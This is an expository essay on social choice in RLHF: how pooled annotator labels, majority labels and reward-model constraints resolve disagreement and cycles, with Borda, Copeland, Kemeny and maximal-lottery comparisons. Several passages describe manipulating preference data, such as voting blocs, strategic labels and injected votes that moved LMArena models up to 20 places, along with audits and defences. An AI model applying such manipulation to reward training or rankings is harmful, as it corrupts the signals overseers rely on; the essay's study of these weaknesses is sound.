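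A reward model combines labels from many pairs, so an annotator's influence also depends on how many labels they supply. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) quantify this influence in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the training questions match those the model will face later. Under these assumptions, a model fitted to pooled labels benefits or harms each person, on average, exactly as much as picking a random labeller for each question and following their choice. Each labeller's chance of being picked is their share of the labels on that question.

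If labels contain no noise and each annotator's share of the labels is the same on every question, the result is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which the preference of one person drawn by lottery decides the outcome, whereas Arrow's dictator decides every outcome. An annotator who supplied 2 per cent of all labels has about 2 per cent of the power, but one who supplied 30 per cent of the labels on medical prompts has about 30 per cent of the power on those prompts. The equivalence requires a model that chooses between responses with the fitted probabilities, because a model that always picks the higher-scoring response would always favour the side with more labels.

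### Annotators who vote together

A group that votes alike can decide the result even when it is much smaller than a majority. Suppose 21 of 101 annotators always prefer the same response, and the other 80 each choose at random. The bloc wins if at least 30 of the 80 agree with it. On average 40 will, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the bloc wins about 99 per cent of the time.

| Bloc size, out of 101 | Bloc gets its way |
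|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 11 | 88% |
| 21 | 99% |

If the other annotators vote at random, the share of the pool that a bloc needs to decide the majority shrinks as the pool grows, because random votes tend to cancel. In a pool of 10,001, a bloc of about 230, or 2.3 per cent, wins 99 per cent of the time. A bloc whose members share a complete ranking also makes cycles less likely. When a pool of 101 ranks three responses and 80 of them rank at random, a bloc of the other 21 reduces the chance of a cycle from nearly 9 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. A majority order without cycles from a large panel may therefore be the ranking of a fifth of its members.

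A bloc of 21 annotators can decide the result only when the other 80 are divided. If the others favour the opposite response by 60 per cent to 40, the bloc's choice wins 71 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent if the bloc's members voted like everyone else. If the others favour the opposite response by 84 per cent to 16, the bloc's choice almost never wins.

Sending each pair to three annotators drawn at random from the 101 limits the bloc's success on an evenly split pair to 65 per cent. But a reward model trained on many similar pairs can undo this protection. About 60 per cent of the labels will favour the bloc's kind of response, so under the Bradley–Terry formula those responses will score about 0.42 higher. Training that always favours the higher score would then produce the result the bloc wants nearly every time.

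Annotators can form a bloc without planning to, for example when a team has the same trainer or when several accounts use the same language model to write their labels.

### Auditing who decided

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors as an implicit aggregation rule. An audit reveals that rule and requires little more than an annotator identifier on every label.

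The simplest measure of an annotator's influence is their share of the labels. In a project with 40 annotators, an equal share would be 2.5 per cent. The auditor should calculate shares separately for each topic and for comparisons with a single label, because an annotator with a modest overall share can still control the results on one topic.

Next, the auditor leaves out one annotator at a time and recounts the majorities. In an odd panel, this can turn a one-vote majority into a tie but can never reverse a result. The auditor should therefore count new ties as well as reversals, because counting only reversals would show no influence. In the 101-annotator example from Feld and Grofman, removing the exceptional annotator leaves two of the three pairs tied 50 to 50, and the cycle disappears.

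Leaving out every annotator from one supplier, country or training cohort can reverse results, but so can leaving out any group of that size. The auditor should therefore compare the number of changes with the number that occur after removing random groups that supplied as many labels. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of baseline for public rankings of language models, which are based on Bradley–Terry scores fitted to users' votes. It measured how much the presence of one family of models changed the ranking of the others. Removing random votes accounted for some but not all of the change.

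Majority counts aren't enough to identify the decisive votes when the result depends on a fitted score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a quick test that estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two scores, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the scores to check whether their order changes. On one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which uses carefully written questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

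In the first result, the top two models were almost tied, and in a near tie many small sets of votes could be pivotal, so the result doesn't mean that two voters controlled the leaderboard. For a labelling project, it would be more useful to add up each annotator's estimated contributions and see whether the same few people keep appearing. The method can miss fragile results, but it confirms every change it reports by refitting. It is also built for simple Bradley–Terry models. Refitting a large reward model takes far more compute, so an auditor might keep the network fixed and refit only the final layer that produces the score.

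Tie-breaks can let one person decide a result without the vote count showing it. If four annotators judge a pair on which opinion is evenly split, they tie 37.5 per cent of the time. A senior reviewer who breaks those ties decides more than a third of such pairs alone. A script that breaks ties by keeping the first label received lets the fastest annotator decide them instead. The audit should record how many labels came from tie-breaks and who decided each one.

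Screening can matter even more, because it can change the majority before labelling begins. Suppose 55 of 100 applicants prefer short answers and 45 prefer detailed ones, and the developer's researchers prefer detail. If a test of agreement with the researchers passes 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second, the panel will have 33 people who prefer short answers and 36 who prefer detail. If the developer keeps the rejected applicants' test answers, an auditor can recount with those answers included.

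Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring whether annotators repeat their own answers, instead of whether their answers match an expert's. This reduces the expert's influence over who stays on the project, since an annotator can disagree with the expert and still be consistent. This check doesn't catch an annotator who is consistently dishonest.

### Annotators who label strategically

Annotators who understand how a developer combines labels may be able to get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. A theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite from the 1970s shows that some voter can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that picks one winner from rankings, allows at least three options to win, and doesn't let a single voter control the result.

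The five-annotator example above contains such a lie. Suppose two annotators truly rank B ≻ A ≻ C and the other three rank A ≻ B ≻ C. Honest labels give A the highest score. If the two pretend to prefer C to A, B gets the highest score instead, even though they haven't changed their votes on A and B. Under pairwise majority voting the lie would fail, because A would still beat both rivals by 3 to 2.

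Fleisig and colleagues tested this weakness on about 100,000 votes from the LMArena leaderboard. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, even though many of those votes were on pairs that didn't include the model being promoted. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival moved one model from 19th place to 4th. In a labelling project, the people who choose which responses go into a slate could influence the result in a similar way, so an audit should cover them as well as the annotators.

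They also tried a defence that gives more weight to wins by strong models. The largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. That would prevent the trick in the five-annotator example, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it can't prevent every trick.

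In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two training methods designed for labellers with different preferences and found that neither was strategyproof, meaning that labellers could sometimes benefit from labelling dishonestly. With one of the methods, a single strategic labeller could make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cared about. A strategyproof method would prevent this, but without further assumptions, any such method with k labellers can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit.

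Their own method leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature, then takes the median value for every feature. Exaggerating doesn't help much, for the same reason that an extreme favourite doesn't move the median in single-peaked voting. This incentive shrinks as each labeller provides more labels. The guarantee requires the model to be able to adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful when, for example, more thorough answers are nearly always longer.

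Wojtowicz and colleagues are more favourable to ordinary pooled training, which is strategyproof in their framework when labels contain no noise. The two results differ mainly in what happens after the labels are combined. In the first, the trained model picks whatever maximises the estimated average benefit, so an exaggerated preference can change the winner. In the second, the model mixes responses roughly in proportion to the votes, so a false label only moves the mixture away from what the labeller wanted. A drawback of the mixture is that the weak preferences of many people can override the strong preferences of a few.

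Developers can also use payments to encourage honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies a classic scheme to resource allocation problems, charging participants for the losses their reports impose on others. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real settings. Paid annotators rarely have much to gain from the finished model, so carelessness is probably a more common problem than strategic labelling. To address carelessness, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose bonuses proportional to measured consistency. Strategic labelling is a more realistic worry when feedback comes from volunteers, activists or a company's competitors.

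When the correct answer can be checked later, a developer can give more weight to annotators who were right. Hao and Duan (2026) do this in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* for questions such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can later confirm. They proved that workers then have no reason to misreport, and that the total loss relative to always following the most accurate worker grows only with the square root of time. Sensors can't check subjective judgments, however, such as whether an answer was too blunt. The better the method works, the more weight it shifts to a single worker, who may end up deciding most of the labels.

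## Training the reward model on a disputed majority

When annotators disagree, the scores that a reward model learns depend on whether the developer trains it on every individual vote or on one majority label per pair. They also depend on how freely the model can set each score.

### Training on every vote

Suppose annotators have compared every pair of responses equally often, and training can set each response's score separately. Let $p(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The logistic loss reaches its minimum when a tiny change in any one score leaves it unchanged. For each response $y$, that condition is

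$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} p(y \succ z)$$

The left side sums the vote shares that the fitted model predicts for $y$ against each of the other responses. The right side sums the actual shares, so it equals the Borda score of $y$ times $n-1$. The fitted model therefore matches every response's total, even if it mispredicts the share for every individual pair.

The fitted scores therefore rank the responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues prove this by also counting each response as tying with itself, which adds 1/2 to both sides. The left side is then the same function for every response, $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$, evaluated at that response's score. Since $f$ rises with $t$, a response with a larger total always has a larger score. They trace the condition back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

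This can override a majority's first choice. Of the five annotators from the previous section, three rank A ≻ B ≻ C and two rank B ≻ C ≻ A. A's shares are 0.6 against B and 0.6 against C, a total of 1.2. B's are 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, a total of 1.4, and C's total is 0.4. B therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five annotators rank A first.

| Pair | Actual votes | Fitted model predicts |
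|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions add up to the right totals, but the first one is on the wrong side of 50 per cent.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same profile, with colours in place of responses, to argue that standard RLHF gives the wrong answer. They think a model should return whatever a majority ranks first. They also point out that B leads only because C is included, and that with A and B alone, A would win by 60 per cent to 40.

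The reward model's ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If the developer collected more than twice as many labels for A–B as for each of the other two pairs, the same five annotators would produce a reward model that ranks A first. Sampling pairs unevenly, perhaps to get more labels on close contests, therefore changes the voting rule.

Training the language model then magnifies the differences in reward. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model. B's reward is only about 0.31 higher than A's, but when β is 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of B against A by more than 20.

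On the basic three-annotator cycle, every response has a Borda score of one half, so all three fitted scores are equal. The model predicts an even split on each pair, but the real split is two to one. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, the lowest that any set of scores can achieve, against 0.637 for a model that predicted the true shares. In practice the scores won't be exactly equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect chance variation in training to leave one response slightly ahead, and the language model would then favour it for no good reason.

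### Training on majority labels

A developer can instead replace the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The condition above still holds, but every share on the right becomes 0 or 1, so the total is the number of majority contests the response wins, which is its Copeland score. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a reward model trained on majority labels ranks responses by Copeland score, if every annotator has ranked all the responses and the model can give each response any score.

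In the five-annotator example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A has the highest Copeland score and comes first. When the majority order is complete, the Copeland scores of n responses run from n − 1 down to 0 and give the same order. A Condorcet winner always comes first, even if there is a cycle among the other responses.

The Copeland order also respects unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to that response. So y beats every response that z beats, and also beats z, which gives y at least one more win than z.

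In the five-annotator example, no finite scores minimise the loss. All three labels agree with the order A, B, C, so widening the gaps between the scores always reduces the loss. In a real project, the size of the gaps depends on when training stops and how strongly the developer penalises large scores, so it doesn't show how many annotators were on each side.

Majority labels don't resolve a real cycle, either. In the basic cycle each response has one win, so the scores are equal again.

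### When each pair has one label

Xiao and colleagues use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda scores can override majorities. Developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, so the share of labels favoring a response is always 0 or 1, and ordinary training is the same as majority-label training. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner or a complete order, the fitted scores will recover it.

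The theorem is correct, but the "majority" on each pair is one person. If one annotator ranks the whole slate, as OpenAI's contractors did, the labels can't form a cycle, and the order that training recovers is simply that annotator's ranking. If different people label each pair, the result can be further from the population's majority than a single ranking would be. Suppose the population is split like the five annotators, and a different random person labels each of the three pairs:

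| What the three labels show | Chance |
|---|---|
| A beats both others | 36% |
| B beats both others | 40% |
| A cycle | 24% |

B wins more often than A, although 60 per cent of the population ranks A first. A randomly chosen person asked for a complete ranking would put A first 60 per cent of the time.

The proof also treats each slate separately. A neural reward model learns from many prompts at once, and if similar disagreements recur across them, the single labels will split in roughly the population's proportions. The model may then average these labels, which would move its ranking back towards the Borda order. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of keeping labelling costs down, and recommend majority labels for developers who collect several votes per pair.

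### What a majority label leaves out

A 51 per cent majority and a unanimous vote produce the same label. If 101 annotators split 51 to 50 on one pair of responses and 101 to 0 on another, training treats both labels as equally certain. If every vote were kept, a reward model trained on the first pair alone would score the preferred response about 0.02 higher than the other, while the gap for the second pair would grow for as long as training continued.

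Majority labels discard minority preferences as well as the margin of each vote. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two responses that split five annotators 3 to 2. Fitted to all five votes, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first response a reward that is log 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the second's. A model that chose between the two in proportion to $e^r$ would give the first response 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. If a majority label replaced the five votes, the training data would contain no record that two annotators disagreed.

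Whether that is a loss depends on the question. If the annotators were judging which of two dosages is correct, the minority was probably wrong, and there is no reason for the model to give the minority's answer 40 per cent of the time. If they were choosing between a formal and a friendly tone, the minority's preference is as legitimate as the majority's. A developer who stores the individual votes can either train on them directly or compute majority labels from them.

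### Reward models that can't set every score separately

So far, we have assumed that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all scores from shared parameters, so it can fail to score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the first.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, where each response has a fixed list of features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. A developer gets this kind of reward model by freezing a language model and training only a final scoring layer. Ge and colleagues prove that such a model, trained on every vote, can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. The result holds for the logistic loss and a wide range of other convex losses.

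A small version of their construction uses two features and four responses: A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1), C at (0, 0), and D, almost a copy of C, at (−0.001, 0.001). Sixty per cent of annotators give the features weights of 1 and 3, so they rank A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C. The rest want less of the first feature and ignore the second, so they rank D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A. Everyone prefers D to C, but the reward model's best-fitting weights, about 0.20 and 0.10, put D slightly below C.

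The fit goes wrong because the two features have to account for all six pairs at once. Pairs such as A and C are far apart, so changing the weights has a large effect on the gap between their scores, and getting them right reduces the loss much more than getting C and D right. The error in this example is tiny, and the model would follow the unanimous votes for D over C if D were a hundred times further from C. However, the fitted weights would still undervalue what makes D better when the model scores new responses.

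Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward trained on majority labels reproduces the majority order whenever some linear reward can express it. But they also prove that any linear method that uses only majority labels must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. This doesn't conflict with the result of Xiao and colleagues, which assumes that the reward can give each response any score.

Their own method satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the response with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward could rank there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This requires solving roughly n² small linear programs. The method assumes that each annotator's ranking matches some linear reward, which guarantees that at least one ranking qualifies.

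#### Larger and more flexible models

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that rewards more flexible than linear ones can fail too. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a slate and three annotators for which training contradicts a unanimous preference. Eight responses are enough for degree two, and the number grows roughly with the square of the degree. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters.

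These are worst cases, built for a model of a known size. They show that no fixed amount of flexibility is always enough, but not that a reward model with billions of parameters often contradicts unanimous votes on slates of nine responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success by changing the data. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward matches unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions in feature space. It can still get the majority order wrong. No real dataset is spread that evenly, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

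Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and comparisons as given. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and, if there is no cycle, every majority preference. This is always possible, but a new response has no correction, so only the linear part can score it. A second version of the method therefore penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong. On a dataset with individual annotators' labels, the resulting linear reward had 16.12 per cent fewer violations than one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

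| Reward model | Trained on | Always keeps unanimous preferences? | Always keeps the majority order, if there is one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free scores | every vote | yes | no |
| Free scores | majority labels | yes | yes |
| Linear | every vote | no | no |
| Linear | majority labels | no | yes, if a linear reward can express it |
| Linear, evenly spread comparisons | every vote | yes, with further assumptions | no |
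| Polynomial of fixed degree | every vote | no | no |

Richer features also expose more cycles. In an example from Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, three responses, each with two binary features, form a cycle with two-to-one majorities. A model that uses only the first feature must give two of the responses equal scores because it can't distinguish them. Adding the second feature lets the model distinguish all three, but it then fails because no scores can fit a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart prove that the avoidable part of the loss splits into two components, one from distinctions the features miss and one from contradictory preferences that no scores can fit.

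In experiments on three preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. If the scoring layer is flexible enough, a model with more features can do anything a model with fewer can, so its best possible loss can't be higher. The increase in loss with more features presumably came from how the scores were fitted, so it isn't a reason to hide cycles by using a cruder model.

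### Five ways to handle a real cycle

Suppose that on one slate, 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C and 55 per cent prefer C to A. The Borda totals are 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C, so training on every vote gives the order B, A, C. Training on majority labels gives a three-way tie. The developer cannot tell from either result that there was a cycle.

#### Collect more labels

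The 55 per cent majority is the narrowest, and it takes at least 400 votes to put it two standard errors from a tie. With fewer votes, the cycle may be an accident of who was on the panel, and collecting more labels is the right response because every other method would be relying on noise. But labels are expensive, so buying 400 votes for one slate makes little sense unless the same disagreement affects many prompts. If the cycle remains after more labels are collected, the developer still has to choose between the options below.

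#### Split the labels by context or group

Some cycles arise because annotators are answering different questions. In the router example, annotators who put brevity first might be thinking of a user reading on a phone. If the prompt reveals that context, a reward model that takes it into account can learn a consistent order for each situation without letting one annotator's preferences override another's.

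When the difference lies in the annotators, developers can train a separate reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues describe this approach and a variant that skips the grouping and fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares. Xiao and colleagues propose weighting each group's preferred mix of responses by the group's size, which gives each response in the basic cycle a third of the probability. They show that ordinary reward training doesn't produce this weighted mix in general.

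Splitting annotators into groups, each with its own model, keeps the most information about who wanted what. It requires annotator identifiers and enough labels per group, and the majority preferences within a group can still form a cycle. The developer must also decide which group's model to use for each user. Letting users choose avoids imposing one group's taste on another, but Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

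#### Choose the order that overrides the fewest votes

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual votes, counted over all pairs. In the example, the order A, B, C overrides 40 per cent of annotators on the first pair, 30 per cent on the second and 55 per cent on the third, or 1.25 votes per annotator in total. The total is 1.35 for B, C, A, 1.55 for C, A, B, and at least 1.45 for each of the other three orders, so the Kemeny order is A, B, C.

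Kemeny's rule suits a developer who needs one order and wants to explain it. The developer can say that the majorities conflicted and the order overrides the narrowest one. If there is a complete majority order, Kemeny's rule returns it. Finding the best order is slow for very large slates, but a computer can try all 362,880 orders of nine responses.

Nasipuri and colleagues do something similar before training. They remove enough majority labels to break every cycle, but never a unanimous one, and require the reward to match the rest. A fast approximation sorts the responses by how heavily they lose and drops the labels that contradict that order.

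When the majorities in a cycle are equally large, the Kemeny rule produces a tie. On the basic cycle, three orders tie, and the developer has to pick one arbitrarily. Ge and colleagues found that restricting the Kemeny rule to rankings a linear reward model can express sometimes makes it contradict a unanimous preference, which the ordinary rule never does. The trained reward model also does not record that 55 per cent of annotators disagreed with its ranking of A over C.

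#### Train a model that can represent a cycle

A pairwise preference model, like the one *CharacterFlywheel* uses for evaluation, can represent a cycle. The simplest kind, such as PairRM, takes both responses as input together, so the number of model runs needed to compare K responses this way grows with K².

The General Preference Model avoids this by running each response through the model once to get a vector. It then computes the preference between two responses from their vectors, using a formula that changes sign when the responses swap places. For vectors of length 1 in two dimensions, the formula can be a constant times the sine of the angle from one vector to the other. If three responses are 120 degrees apart on a circle, each beats the next. With a constant of about 0.8, each wins two thirds of the vote against the next, so the model fits the basic cycle exactly.

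That model has difficulty representing a fourth response that beats the other three, as in the example from Liu and colleagues. On the circle, a response can beat only those within half a turn in one direction, and the other three are spread around the whole circle. More dimensions help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model cannot also represent an overall winner. Their own model adds an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic part, so it can represent a clear winner by giving it a high reward.

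With a small Gemma model, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23 percentage points. Combined with a new training method, it also produced language models that did better on two chat benchmarks. These gains don't show that human preferences contain many cycles, since a more flexible model can score higher for other reasons. Even when the reward model can represent a cycle, the developer still needs a rule for deciding what the language model should answer based on pairwise preferences.

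#### Use a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery is a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. One mix beats another if a response drawn from the first has a positive expected majority margin over a response drawn from the second. A maximal lottery always exists because it is the optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player picks a response and the payoff is the margin between the two picks. A linear program can find it.

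In the example, A beats B by a margin of 0.2 (60 per cent minus 40), B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.1. Let a, b and c be the weights on A, B and C. None of the three responses should beat the mix, and in a three-way cycle this means that each exactly ties with it:

- Against A: 0.1c = 0.2b
- Against B: 0.2a = 0.4c
- Against C: 0.4b = 0.1a

So c is twice b and a is four times b. Since the weights add up to 1, they are 4/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 2/7 for C. B has the highest Borda score but gets the smallest weight.

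| Method | Result for the example |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on every vote | B, then A, then C |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | three-way tie |
| Kemeny | A, then B, then C |
| Maximal lottery | A 57%, B 14%, C 29% |

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the weight. On the basic cycle, each response gets a third. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the total weight on that response and its copy. By contrast, Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores can shift when a slate contains many versions of the same answer, which is common when one language model wrote every response. Near-copies can still affect the lottery if annotators have slight preferences among them.

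Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Rémi Munos and colleagues in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. It replaces the reward score with a pairwise preference model and trains a policy to be preferred as often as possible over the strongest competing policy. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the method approximates a maximal lottery, and in their controlled experiments it followed majorities and handled cycles better than standard RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the trained policy won't match the lottery exactly.

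The main argument for the lottery is that it doesn't declare a winner when the majority preferences don't produce one. But it doesn't give annotators proportional influence, since a response that beats each of the others with 51 per cent of the vote gets all the probability. Individual answers also remain disputed. When the model returns A, 55 per cent of annotators would still have preferred C. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers, which is fine if they asked for a poem but hard to defend if the model refuses only one of them.

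A response can also lose weight in the lottery when it gains votes, because each response's weight depends on the margin between the other two. If B's majority over C grew from 70 to 80 per cent, B's weight would fall to 11 per cent, with A at 67 per cent and C at 22 per cent.

### How much benefit each rule guarantees

Majorities and rankings don't record how much a response is worth to anyone, so a rule that relies on them can fall short of the best average benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large this shortfall can be. They assume that a response $y$ is worth $u(y)$, between 0 and 1, to a given user, who prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y) - u(z)))$. With a larger $\eta$, users more reliably pick the response that is better for them. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit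 to the average benefit the rule delivers.

Their bound for maximal lotteries has a short proof. Let L be 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and η, which is smaller because the curve flattens. Write U for average benefit. For any two responses or mixes of responses, the first one's expected vote share, minus one half, is at most

$$\eta\,\big(L\,U(\text{first}) - \ell\,U(\text{second})\big)$$

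A maximal lottery at least ties with every other mix, including the one with the best average benefit. So with the lottery first and the best mix second, this expression can't be negative, and

$$\frac{U(\text{best})}{U(\text{lottery})} \le \frac{L}{\ell} = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The proof for Borda uses the same kind of inequality twice, so its bound is the square of this ratio.

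| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lottery guarantees at least | Borda guarantees at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 76% of the best average | 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 20% | 4% |

The Borda column may be too pessimistic, because Gölz and colleagues know only that Borda's true worst case lies between roughly η and η² when η is large. That is still worse than the lottery's worst case. They also prove that no rule can beat the lottery's guarantee if each user supplies one comparison. Their proof uses a population in which a small minority values one response highly and everyone else slightly prefers the others. Every pair splits evenly, so the votes can't be used to identify the response the minority values highly.

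The gap between RLHF and Nash learning widens when the language model has to stay close to its original version. Nash learning has the same guarantee as before, now measured against the best policy that drifts no further from the original, while the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially in η. In the paper's example, annotators compare A and B almost entirely with a popular response C, and B does slightly better against C because a tiny minority loves B. The original language model almost never produces C, so training has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B even though A is far better on average. This example requires the compared responses to be very different from those the language model writes. How badly RLHF can do when the two match is still an open question.

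### The case for a Borda compromise

These are worst-case guarantees, and Borda may well do better in a given dispute. In the five-annotator example, the lottery returns A and Borda returns B. Suppose the three annotators who rank A first value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the other two value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. Borda's choice then has the higher average value, with B at 0.94 and A at 0.60.

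Different values can reverse this without changing anyone's ranking. If the three value B at 0.1, and the other two value C at 0.95 and A at 0.9, A is worth 0.96 on average and B 0.46. The votes are the same in both cases, so choosing a rule means guessing which case is more typical. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

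When one general-purpose assistant answers millions of people, a bland answer that few users dislike is often a reasonable choice. Borda also needs no new training method and uses every vote. A developer who chooses it should compare all pairs equally often and remove near-duplicates from the slate, because both affect the result. Borda is a poor choice when a majority verdict is supposed to be binding, or when the question has a right answer that a compromise would miss.

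Asking annotators for more than a bare preference would reduce the need for the guess. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator, but not one, provide enough information about the mix of preferences in a population to optimise for many different goals. How long an annotator takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel.

None of these methods corrects a bias that the annotators share, because they all start from the same votes. In the 60–70–55 example, suppose B is the longest response and the annotators' shared preference for length raises its share against A from 40 to 55 per cent. B now beats both other responses, so the cycle disappears. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all rank B first, and the maximal lottery always selects it.
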